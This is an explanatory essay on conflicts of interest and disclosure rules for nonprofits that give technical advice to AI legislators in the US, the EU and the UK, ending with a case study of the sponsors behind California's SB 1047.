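# Independence and conflicts of interest in nonprofit technical advice to AI legislators

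## What independence means for a technical adviser

A technical adviser to a legislature is a person or organisation that tells lawmakers how a technology works, what risks it poses or how a proposed rule would operate. Nonprofits do much of this work on artificial intelligence (AI) in Washington, Brussels and the American state capitals. They include research institutes, organisations that test AI models, think tanks, fellowship programmes and campaign groups. Lawmakers seldom pay them, so they rely on other funders, some of whom own shares in the companies that a law would regulate. Some advisers need those companies' cooperation to do their work, and some campaign for the bills on which they advise. Critics often use "conflicted", "captured" and "biased" interchangeably to describe such advisers, but the terms have different meanings, which people in medicine and science advice worked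 out decades ago.

### Why lawmakers depend on outsiders

The US Congress used to employ technical experts in an office of its own. The idea grew out of a complaint about conflicts of interest in 1963, when Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees took their expert advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved a programme. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), by the Congressional Research Service, quotes his speech. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), under a board of six senators and six representatives split evenly by party. The founding law barred the director and deputy director from any other employment, and from any position in an organisation with which the office did business. OTA's reports set out options without recommending one. The office produced about 750 assessments and papers in a little over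 two decades.

Congress withdrew funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, amid a wider drive to shrink government. Critics said that OTA duplicated the work of other agencies, reported too slowly for the legislative calendar and sometimes showed bias. The Senate voted 54 to 45 to set aside an amendment that would have saved it, according to *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) by COSSA, an association of social scientists. In its farewell notice, OTA (1996) gave its closing date as 29 September 1995 and its full-time staff as 143.

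Congress has had some technical help since. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit agency, runs a science and technology team that grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). That is more than OTA employed at the end, and the team has published several assessments of generative AI. But it also covers fusion energy, water sensors and vaccines, and GAO as a whole is shrinking. The staffing in GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) is 10.2% below the level at the end of fiscal 2024. Congressional committees employ a third fewer staff than in 1994, according to the R Street Institute's *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress*. Senate offices also cannot easily check claims about the newest systems themselves, because they have chatbots but are not authorised to use the more advanced tools at the centre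 of the safety debate, as McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*.

Five members of the House introduced a bill in October 2026 to revive the Office of Technology Assessment under a new name. In Rep. Don Beyer's press release, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), the bill's lead sponsor calls for "an office of independent experts". The bill specifies no funding. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or industry might staff the office for up to a year. An engineer on leave from an AI company has an employer to go back to, so a public office staffed that way would need conflict rules as much as any nonprofit does.

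Demand for advice keeps growing. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026. Company-sponsored briefings and lobbyists supply much of what Congress hears. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent $6 million combined. Nonprofits of several kinds are the main alternative.

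An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests the models of an AI lab (a company that trains the most capable models) or reviews the lab's safety claims. METR, a Californian nonprofit, is a well-known example. A think tank publishes analysis and briefs staff. A fellowship programme places people in government. TechCongress places technologists in the offices of members of Congress, and the Horizon Fellowship places them in Congress and federal agencies. An advocacy group works for or against particular laws. An industry-funded body may do any of these things, but gets a large part of its funding from AI companies.

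Few organisations fit a single category. The Foundation for American Innovation, for example, is a think tank that also trains congressional staff through its own fellowship and co-sponsors a network that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Independence depends on an adviser's particular ties, so a label such as "think tank" conveys little about it.

### Conflict of interest

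The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, who wrote for doctors in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). He defined a conflict as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003). The primary interest is whatever the professional is there to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The secondary interest is something else the professional stands to gain, such as money.

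In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, adopted a similar definition in a report on medical research and practice. The report's chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* replaces Thompson's "tends to be" with circumstances that create "a risk" of undue influence. This small change is useful because a risk can exist even when nothing goes wrong.

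Secondary interests are mostly respectable. People want to earn a living, advance their careers and help their friends, and these aims become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. The committee favored stricter rules for money than for ambition or friendship because money is easier to measure and regulate. It did not claim that money corrupts more. It also thought small sums could do harm, since research suggests that even cheap gifts can sway decisions without the recipient noticing.

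The medical definition can be extended to someone advising a legislature, whose natural primary interest is an accurate and complete account of the technology and of what a rule would do. An employee of a campaign group faces a difficulty that doctors rarely do, because they owe honest advice to the legislator and loyal work to the cause, and may sincerely regard both as primary. The National Academies chapter calls a clash between two duties a "conflict of obligation", and neither duty automatically takes priority. A legislator who relies on such a person for facts needs to know about the second duty.

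On this definition, saying that someone has a conflict of interest describes their situation, not their character, though people tend to take it as an insult. A completely honest person in the same situation would have the same conflict. The committee argued for looking at circumstances instead of motives because outsiders can almost never establish motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Where a secondary interest has in fact distorted someone's judgment, the committee held that the matter is no longer mainly a conflict of interest but another kind of offence, such as misconduct or taking kickbacks, which calls for different procedures and evidence.

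The common reply "judge my advice, not my funding" is a much stronger argument among experts, who can check a claim whoever makes it, than in a legislature. Legislators ask for advice because they cannot judge it unaided, and an error may come to light only after the law has passed. The reply also doesn't address public confidence, which the committee counted as the second purpose of conflict rules, alongside sound judgment.

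The definition also protects advisers. The committee disliked the phrase "appearance of a conflict" because it invites accusations based on whatever looks suspicious to an uninformed or hostile observer. The committee wanted accusations limited to circumstances that a policy specifies in advance, based on past experience. The same test should then apply to a lab-funded critic of a bill and a foundation-funded supporter of it.

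Conflicts also vary in severity. The committee judged the likelihood of undue influence by the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's discretion. It judged the possible harm by the importance of the primary interest, the number of people a decision affects, and how much independent review the work gets. The last two factors can make conflicts in AI advice more harmful. A definition in a state law may bind every large developer in the market, and an adviser may suggest its wording in a private meeting.

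### Bias, and why it gets a different remedy

The National Academies, the private nonprofit institution that Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the government on science, appoint committees of experts. Under their older rules for choosing members, the *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003), a conflict of interest "means something more than individual bias" and requires an interest, ordinarily financial, that the committee's work could directly affect. Bias concerns views that a person holds for largely intellectual reasons or through close association with a group.

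The National Academies' current *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2025) has different remedies for strong views and financial conflicts, though it does not define bias separately. A person with strong views, or with close links to a group that has taken a strong position, may serve if they are still open to changing their mind. The Academies may then add members with contrasting views. A person with a financial conflict may serve only if the Academies can find nobody else who has the expertise, is available and is free of conflict. The Academies must then publish the conflict on their website and in the committee's report.

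The definition of a financial interest is fairly precise. The committee's work must be able to affect the interest "directly and predictably". Shares count if they are worth $15,000 or more, but diversified funds do not. Current employment by an affected organisation counts whatever the salary, as do paid consulting for it and a seat on its board, paid or unpaid. Research funding from such an organisation also counts, unless the funder awarded it on merit and put no restrictions on the research or its publication.

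Members must also disclose some ties from the past five years that do not disqualify them. These include former jobs at affected companies, a spouse's employment, the member's own published positions, and work for any organisation that has taken a public stand on the central issue. So a former board member of a nonprofit that campaigned on the issue may sit on the committee, and readers of its report will know about the tie.

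It makes sense to treat opinions and financial interests differently. Almost everyone who knows a subject well has opinions about it, so banning opinions would exclude almost every expert, while people with opposing opinions can correct each other in open argument. A shareholder is usually easier to replace with someone equally knowledgeable who owns no shares. This is less true in AI because many of the people who best understand the technology work for the companies that build it, as Transformer notes. The exception for unavoidable conflicts could therefore easily become routine.

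The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued in POGO (2021) that the Academies' definition, before its 2025 revision, was too narrow and had loopholes. For nonprofits that advise legislatures, the larger problem is that the Academies' rules do not bind them. The Academies can balance a committee because they choose all its members, but nobody chooses which nonprofits call on a senator's office. Apart from whatever disclosure the law requires, balance there depends on which groups turn up.

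### Four roles, and a fifth in disguise

Advisers also differ in what they are trying to do. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. sorted them into four roles in his book *The Honest Broker* and restates the scheme in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*. The pure scientist does research and keeps out of policy, though Pielke doubts such a person exists. The science arbiter answers questions that science can settle, such as whether a given test detects a given capability. The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one option. The honest broker tries to clarify or widen the choice, as a travel website does by showing a customer every flight.

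Pielke considers advocates essential to democracy, but he objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who pushes a preferred policy while posing as a neutral scientist. Even an adviser with no financial ties can do this, and one whose salary comes from an AI company can still be open about their advocacy.

Real advisers rarely hold one role for a whole meeting. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, offers lawmakers technical assistance, which is arbiter's work. It also publishes dozens of policy recommendations for them to turn into bills, and in *I Want My OTA* (2026) it campaigns for the return of a congressional office that would do some of the same work. It does all this openly, so it isn't a stealth advocate, but a staffer on the phone may not know which role the adviser is playing. Pielke concedes much of this, writing that any one individual will find it very hard to be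 an arbiter or an honest broker on a heated issue, and that committees do both better. Even a committee may fall short. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, Pielke accuses the UN's climate panel of stealth advocacy.

The political theorist Charles Lindblom raised a deeper objection, that all analysis serves some constituency. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, from 4S, a scholarly society for the study of science, gives a version in which the best an expert can be is a "thoughtful partisan", who admits to serving certain values and still tries to help solve the shared problem. This seems close to right for contested AI bills. If so, it is futile to demand advisers with no point of view, but still useful to demand that they state their point of view and what they stand to gain.

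### Sorting the ties of one adviser

Six kinds of tie keep recurring among advisers on AI law:

- grants
- equity, meaning shares or options in a company
- past or hoped-for jobs, including contracts that a new law would create
- in-kind support, such as free computing or early access to models
- personal relationships
- advocacy positions

For each of them it helps to ask who gains, how much, and whether the gain favours the bill or its defeat.

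Ruth Hallam is an invented adviser who works for a nonprofit evaluator with a budget of $5 million a year. A state senate committee asks her about a bill that would make every large lab buy an annual outside audit. Labs A, B and C all oppose the bill. The last column applies the National Academies' 2025 rules as if she were joining one of their committees.

| Tie | Who gains, and how much | Direction | Treatment |
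|---|---|---|---|
| Grant of $2 million a year to her employer from a foundation whose founder owns shares in lab A | The employer: 40% of its budget | Unclear until the founder takes a position | No rule squarely fits |
| $40,000 of shares in lab B | Hallam: $400 for each 1% move in the price | Against the bill | Exclusion |
| Job at lab B, which she left three years ago | Nobody, in money | Unclear: loyalty or grudge | Disclosure |
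| Four audits a year that her employer hopes to sell at $500,000 each | The employer: $2 million a year | For the bill | Exclusion |
| Free early access to lab A's models, worth $300,000 a year | The employer: the money, and tests it could not otherwise run | Against, if lab A might withdraw it | Exclusion if it counts as restricted research support; otherwise unclear |
| Husband employed at lab C, owning no shares | The household: his salary, which the bill hardly affects | Weakly against | Disclosure |
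| Signature on an open letter calling for compulsory audits | Nobody | For the bill | Balance with other views |

Hallam's shares in lab B matter least, though a journalist would probably lead with them. If the lab is worth $50 billion, an audit fee of $500,000 comes to 0.001% of its value, or 40 cents on her holding. Delays to new models could cost the lab far more than the fee, but her share of the loss would probably still be small compared with her salary. The largest gain that clearly depends on the bill is the audit income, which creates an interest in passing it that a search for "industry money" would overlook. The grant is just as large, but the rules don't cover it. They apply to research support from organisations with a direct financial interest, and here the founder owns the shares personally while the money goes to Hallam's employer.

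Ties that pull in opposite directions don't cancel out either. Hallam might favour compulsory audits because her employer would sell them, and also favour lenient ones because lab A could cut off her access. Together, these pressures lead to a law that requires many lenient audits. Selling the shares would remove one conflict but neither of these pressures. It would help more if Hallam stayed out of drafting the definition of an auditor, or if someone with no audits to sell reviewed her draft.

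Her advice can be entirely sound even if all of this is true. Showing that a tie had changed her advice would take different evidence, such as a position that shifted when the money arrived or a technical claim that evaluators without the tie reject.

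## What advisers must disclose to legislatures

A legislator who wanted to know about Ruth Hallam's ties would have to rely on what the law requires Hallam, her employer or its funders to disclose. Existing disclosure rules cover witnesses at hearings, lobbyists, charities and official committees, and a technical adviser may fall under several of these rules or none.

### Witnesses in Congress

Anyone who testifies to a House committee in a non-governmental capacity must file a form under the "Truth in Testimony" rule. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2025) reprints the current text. Witnesses must attach a CV and list the source and amount of every federal grant or contract from the past 36 months that relates to the subject of the hearing. They must do the same for money from foreign governments, and neither category has a minimum sum. They must also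 state whether they are a fiduciary (such as a director, officer or adviser) of any organisation with an interest in the subject. The committee must publish the form 24 hours before the witness appears, where practicable, and no later than a day afterwards.

The rule does not require witnesses to disclose private donors because it grew out of a conservative campaign against groups that took federal grants and then lobbied for more. In Philanthropy Roundtable's interview *Truth in Testimony*, Representative John Doolittle, who proposed the rule, called it "another way to skin the cat" after an effort to restrict lobbying by grantees. The New Republic (2021) reports that the House adopted the rule in 1997, extended it to foreign governments in 2015 and added the question about fiduciary roles in 2021. The rule still does not cover payments from foreign companies, a gap Representative Katie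 Hill pointed out during a dispute over Michael Cohen's form, according to the Investigative Reporting Workshop.

Some AI witnesses disclose more than the rule requires. Logan Graham of Anthropic, who testified in December 2025, reported no relevant government money but added that the company had unpaid agreements to let US and British government institutes test its models. An evaluator with an unpaid agreement to test a lab's models could also lawfully leave it off the form. In June 2026 Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum told a House subcommittee that the forum was an "industry-supported non-profit" and named its six member companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The committee published his statement in the same file as *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), by a Google executive.

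Other witnesses write very little. In *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, a form for the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Ramzanali (2025), a director of AI and technology policy, gave "self" as the entity represented and "N/A" for grants. That answer is common and may be accurate. But witnesses need to list only grants that they, or an entity they represent, have received, so someone who testifies as an individual doesn't have to list an employer's grants.

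Witnesses from foreign-policy think tanks often testify in a personal capacity. The New Republic examined 70 witnesses from think tanks with known foreign funding who testified in the first eight months of 2021. Only 14 testified for their organisations, and 29 disclosed any relevant funding. Responsible Statecraft's *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress* found that 90 of 137 think tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee from 2021 to 2024 had appeared in a personal capacity. Nobody seems to have counted this for AI hearings, though they use the same disclosure form.

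The witnesses have a respectable reason for testifying as individuals rather than for their employers. Michael Boskin of the Hoover Institution told The New Republic that scholars don't normally speak for their institutions, a custom derived from academic freedom. The Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, similarly said that it takes no institutional position on policy. The committee is therefore hearing the witness's own opinion, but the employer's funding is still relevant because the witness's salary may depend on it.

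Enforcement is weak. Doolittle's original proposal would have struck from the record the testimony of any witness who failed to disclose, but the House dropped that penalty. Each committee polices its own witnesses. The Financial Services Committee failed to post the forms of 65 witnesses in those eight months of 2021, which a staffer blamed on a technical glitch. Responsible Statecraft reports that later that year Representative Jim Banks and 40 co-sponsors tried to close the personal-capacity gap for foreign government money. A November resolution on the subject did not advance beyond the House Rules Committee, according to Legilist's *Amending the Rules of the House of Representatives* (2021).

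Committees may add their own requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*, the Foreign Affairs Committee asks witnesses about foreign government money they are still negotiating. The House Armed Services Committee has the broadest requirement: since 2018, its form has covered payments and grants from any organisation, "whether public or private", with a material interest in the hearing. Under this requirement, a Hudson Institute fellow testifying on drone swarms disclosed money from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics. The committee's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services* (2026) assign the Pentagon's AI programmes to one of its subcommittees, so some AI witnesses are asked about private funders.

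The Senate has no equivalent rule. Its witnesses generally submit written testimony at least a day ahead, and the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) mentions no disclosure of interests among their obligations. Groups can also put their views on the record without appearing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), the printed record of a hearing on the White House's AI plan, includes submissions from the Consumer Technology Association and other industry groups, none of which had to name their funders under Senate rules.

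### Advice outside the hearing room

Advisers do much of their work in meetings, calls and emails with staff, where Truth in Testimony doesn't apply. The Lobbying Disclosure Act does, but only to organisations that employ at least one "lobbyist" and spend, or expect to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbyist is someone who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over any three months. An outside lobbying firm must register for a client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. These figures come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) and apply until the next inflation adjustment, which is due in 2029, according to Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025).

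The 20% test applies to each person separately. A think tank with five analysts who each spend 15% of their time lobbying Congress need not register, even though together they do three-quarters of a full-time lobbyist's work. Every quarter, a registered organisation reports its spending, the issues and bills it lobbied on, and the names of its lobbyists. It also lists government posts those lobbyists held in the previous 20 years, which can show that a lobbyist used to be a committee staffer. It doesn't have to say which members or staff they met.

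Registered organisations don't have to disclose all their technical advice. The U.S. Senate's *Definitions* lists exceptions to what counts as a lobbying contact, including testimony, material submitted for a hearing record, and written information provided in response to an official's specific request. Suppose a staffer phones an evaluator to ask how a bill should define a dangerous capability, and the evaluator emails back a paragraph that ends up in the bill. The email isn't a lobbying contact. The time spent writing it may still count towards the 20% threshold if it supports other communications that are lobbying contacts, but the public report won't show the exchange.

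Donors are even harder to identify. A registered group must name any other organisation that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards its lobbying and takes an active part in planning or directing that lobbying. The guidance treats "merely donating" as passive. The Act's definition of an organisation excludes individuals, so a donor who gives personally and helps choose the strategy need not be listed as an affiliate. Groups can also lobby through a coalition, and under the statutory text on GovInfo, the client is then the coalition rather than its individual members.

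If a member of Congress asks, anyone making an oral lobbying contact must say whether they are registered, name their client and disclose certain foreign interests. They don't have to name a domestic donor.

### Official advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 comes closest to a conflict-of-interest rule for expert advice. It requires each committee to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and to have safeguards against inappropriate influence by the appointing official or any special interest. Committees must normally announce their meetings, open them to the public and release their papers. Members appointed for their own expertise usually count as temporary government employees. They file a confidential financial disclosure with the agency, and a criminal statute bars them from matters that would affect their finances unless the agency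 grants a waiver. Members who represent an industry or a cause generally file nothing, because they are expected to be partial.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers committees that advise the president or federal agencies, but not those that advise Congress. In the autumn of 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine closed forums on AI, at which lab executives, academics and campaigners briefed senators. If an agency had set up the same group to advise it, the Act would have required a balanced membership and, in most circumstances, open meetings. The senators invited a wide range of people, though the Act did not require them to.

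The Act applies to the National Academies when an agency uses their advice. A 1997 amendment legally requires the committees that produce this advice to follow the core of the Academies' conflict-of-interest policy. Experts whom a nonprofit lends to an agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act are subject to separate ethics rules.

### What American nonprofits report about their money

Most sizeable US nonprofits file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and anyone may read it. Filers with receipts of at least $200,000 or assets of at least $500,000 complete the full form, which shows total income and spending, the pay of directors and senior staff, the amount spent on lobbying, and whether the organisation has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

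A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code generally lists everyone who gave $5,000 or more in the year on an attachment called Schedule B, although many publicly supported charities can use a higher threshold of 2% of contributions. The IRS sees the donors' names, but the public copy normally omits names and addresses and keeps the amounts, so a reader may learn that one person gave $2 million without learning who. Since a 2020 Treasury regulation, nonprofits under section 501(c)(4), which may lobby without limit, have not had to give their donors' names even to the IRS.

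A nonprofit's undisclosed donors can sometimes be found in the tax returns of private foundations, which must publish the grants they make. This doesn't work if the donor gave personally. It also doesn't work if the donor used a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that makes grants on the donor's suggestion, because the charity is listed as the giver. A legislature may also pass a bill before the relevant returns are filed. A nonprofit that received a gift in January 2025 may lawfully file the return covering it in November 2026, 22 months later.

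Non-cash help is harder to trace because nonprofits don't count donated services, or the free use of equipment and facilities, as contributions on Form 990. They may record a total elsewhere on the return, but it won't show which company donated its models or computing time.

Tax law also limits how much a 501(c)(3) charity may lobby. By default lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of its activities, a phrase that nobody has pinned down. Most charities can choose a formula instead. It allows 20% of the first $500,000 of their spending on their charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year. For a charity that spends $5 million, the limit is:

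$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $175,000 = $400,000

Advice often falls outside this limit too. Nonpartisan research doesn't count as lobbying under the formula, even if it reaches a firm conclusion about a bill, as long as it presents the facts fully and fairly and doesn't directly urge readers to contact legislators. Technical advice that a committee requests in writing doesn't count either. The request must come from the committee rather than one member, and the whole committee must be able to see the answer, so members on the other side have a chance to check it. The exception in the Lobbying Disclosure Act doesn't give them that chance.

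### The Bonta ruling and donor privacy

California used to require charities that raised money in the state to give its attorney general their unredacted Schedule B, the tax form that lists major donors. The state promised to keep the names confidential and said it needed them to detect fraud. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the US Supreme Court struck down the requirement 6–3.

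The majority held that compulsory disclosure of donors burdens freedom of association, so a state must tailor it narrowly to an important purpose. California was collecting donors' names from tens of thousands of charities a year and had hardly ever used them to start an investigation. It had also left nearly 2,000 confidential schedules on the attorney general's public website, where the challengers found them. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, objected that the Court had struck down the rule for every charity without evidence that most donors had anything to fear.

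The case for donor privacy goes back to *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Supreme Court stopped segregationist Alabama from obtaining the NAACP's membership list. Donor privacy has support across party lines. The American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP's legal defence fund backed a challenge to California's donor disclosure rule brought by a foundation associated with the conservative Koch network. In AI policy, the person with the most to lose from disclosure might be a lab employee who gives to a group campaigning to regulate the lab. That employee probably also owns shares in the lab, so the donor with the best claim to privacy can also have a financial interest that a legislator would want to know about.

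*Bonta* leaves open whether a legislature could make advisers name their funders, because it concerned bulk collection of donor names from charities that mostly had no business before the legislature. The Court upheld disclosure by paid lobbyists in *United States v. Harriss* (1954), and in 2010 eight justices upheld disclosure of who pays for election advertising. A rule limited to witnesses, large gifts and funders with a stake in the bill would have a much better chance of surviving a court challenge than California's did, though no court has tested one.

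A legislature could also require advisers to disclose a donor's financial interest without naming the donor. For example, a witness might state that a donor who supplies 40% of the organisation's income owns shares in a company the bill would regulate. The committee would then have most of what it needs to judge the risk, but outsiders couldn't check the statement.

### Sacramento

Under California's Political Reform Act, an employee counts as a lobbyist after spending a third or more of their paid time in any month on direct contact with officials to influence legislation or regulations. Contract lobbyists qualify once they earn $2,000 in a month for such contact. An employed analyst who spends a quarter of their time on it could count as a lobbyist under federal law but not in California. An organisation with no lobbyist must still report if it spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence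 state decisions. The reports list the bills and the spending, but generally not a nonprofit's ordinary donors.

California discloses more than Congress does about who is behind a bill. A member of Congress may introduce a bill that a nonprofit drafted without any official document mentioning the nonprofit. In California, committee staff write an analysis of each bill before a hearing, and by long practice they name its sponsor, the outside organisation that proposed the bill and works for its passage. They also list groups that have registered support or opposition. A legislator can usually see who is advocating for the bill on the first pages of the analysis, but not who funds them. SB 813, the state's 2026 law on AI auditors, sets independence rules for auditors but not for people who advise on bills.

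### Brussels and London

The European Union's Transparency Register covers groups that try to influence the Parliament, the Council or the Commission. Registration is legally voluntary, but without it a group can't meet a commissioner, obtain a long-term pass to the Parliament or speak for its cause at a committee's public hearing. The three institutions agreed on the current rules in 2021.

Of these systems, only the register routinely reveals a nonprofit's large private donors. An organisation that declares it does not represent commercial interests must publish its total budget and its main types of funding. It must also name each contributor whose gift exceeds both €10,000 and 10% of the budget, and state the amount. A group that represents its own or its members' commercial interests instead reports what it spends on lobbying, so whether the donor rule applies depends partly on how an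 organisation classifies itself.

The 10% threshold favours organisations with many funders. If eleven AI companies split a nonprofit's budget equally, each would contribute about 9.1% and none would have to be named. The register also leaves out answers to an institution's direct and specific request for facts, data or expertise, much as the American lobbying law does. The experts on the EU's scientific panel for AI file separate declarations of interests.

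Britain has no close equivalent to the register. Its 2014 lobbying law covers consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for paying clients. A nonprofit that lobbies MPs through its own staff doesn't have to register.

The House of Commons is stricter with experts it appoints than with ordinary witnesses. A select committee, which scrutinises a government department or a policy area, may appoint specialist advisers to help with an inquiry. These advisers declare their relevant interests to the committee, which publishes the declarations. Ordinary witnesses have no comparable form, though members may question them about their funding.

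Parliament also employs its own science advisers, at the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. The office started in 1989 with charitable money, and Parliament took over its funding a few years later. Its staff interview researchers, companies, nonprofits and officials, draft a short briefing, and send it to outside reviewers. The briefings name contributors and make no recommendations. An interviewee with a conflict of interest has less influence because someone without that conflict writes the text and other experts check it. Readers still don't learn who funds the interviewees.

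### One nonprofit before five legislatures

Suppose Ruth Hallam's employer is a 501(c)(3) charity, and its $2 million a year comes from the lab A shareholder personally, not through a foundation. The charity still has free access to lab A's models, and it has a $400,000 grant (8% of its budget) from the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, for research on AI testing. Hallam, who isn't a director or officer, gives evidence on a bill about AI audits. The table shows what the rules would require her or her employer to disclose.

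| Setting | The donor | The federal grant | Free model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House, speaking for her employer | Nothing | Source and amount | Nothing |
| US House, speaking for herself | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| House Armed Services Committee, speaking for her employer | Probably nothing, as the donor is not an organisation | Source and amount | Unclear, as no money changes hands |
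| US Senate | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| California legislature | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| European Parliament | Name and amount, but not the shares | Type of funding only, at 8% of the budget | Nothing |
| House of Commons, as a witness | Only if members ask | Only if members ask | Only if members ask |
| House of Commons, as a specialist adviser | Only if it counts as one of her relevant interests | As for the donor | As for the donor |

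The grant is the least troubling of the three and the easiest to discover. A staffer could find it in a federal spending database in a few minutes even if Hallam left it off her form. The donor's $2 million would eventually appear on the public copy of Form 990, but without the donor's name.

Only officials in Brussels would get the name, and even they would have to find out about the shares separately. If lab A were a private company, there might be no public list of its shareholders. The free access would probably stay hidden in every jurisdiction unless Hallam, her employer or the lab mentioned it, even though losing it could stop her employer's work.

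The Armed Services form could reveal all three ties if the committee extended it to cover individual donors and non-cash support. Hallam would still have to know that the donor owned the shares, and an employee who doesn't handle fundraising might not.

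## SB 1047: a bill sponsor whose founder co-owned an AI safety company

In 2024 California's legislature faced a real version of Ruth Hallam's problem when it considered SB 1047. The bill would have made developers of the largest AI models test them for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and take precautions before releasing them. One of its three sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit. Dan Hendrycks, who founded and ran CAIS, had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety tools. Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024, after the state Senate and two Assembly committees had approved the bill.

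### From a senator's request to a sponsored bill

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, got the idea for the bill at "A.I. salons" in the city, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future. The New York Times reported this, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author backed the bill and relied on anonymous supporters for inside information. Wiener published an outline bill, SB 294, in September 2023, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. He then asked outside groups to help develop it.

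CAIS was a natural group to ask. In May 2023 it had organised a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it. CAIS set up a separate body, the CAIS Action Fund, to work on legislation. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, said on a podcast in May 2024 that CAIS had been "getting lots of inquiries from policymakers, including Senator Wiener". He added that a 501(c)(3) charity can't do such direct policy work. That overstates the law, which lets charities lobby within limits. Pirate Wires, an online publication critical of the bill, quoted the podcast and placed Wiener's request about co-sponsorship after the fund's creation. Calvin later told the publication that Wiener had asked before the fund existed.

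On either account, a legislator came to CAIS for technical help, and CAIS then also took on the job of getting the bill passed. This is the "conflict of obligation" described in the National Academies chapter, and it would have existed even if Hendrycks had never owned a share in any company.

The other two sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the second group contributed CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups.

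Nobody seems to have published a record of who wrote which clause. Calvin said that the fund "provided technical advising" and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Pirate Wires concluded that the fund wrote the bill "in all but name", but its evidence was Calvin's interview and a detailed thread in which Hendrycks explained the provisions. Both show that CAIS knew the bill well, as one would expect of a sponsor. Wiener himself cited his advisers' standing in the bill's defence, calling it the work of "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" in a joint press release with the sponsors, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). That defence gives people a good reason to ask what his advisers stood to gain.

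Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, and the Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August. The Senate accepted the amendments the next day, by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security".

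### What audits the bill required

The accusation against Hendrycks rested on the bill's requirement for outside audits, which changed a good deal over the summer. The table shows how it appeared in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an intermediate text on Plural Policy and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

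| Version | Outside audits |
|---|---|
| 20 March 2024 | Some developers must conduct audits "as appropriate"; a new state office accredits outside certifiers |
| 5 June 2024 | The state office runs an "optional" accreditation scheme for auditors |
| Committee amendments, 18 June 2024 | From 1 January 2028, developers need a certificate from an accredited auditor before they use or release a large model |
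| Intermediate text | From 1 January 2028, developers must hire an outside auditor every year |
| Final text, August 2024 | From 1 January 2026, developers must hire an outside auditor every year |

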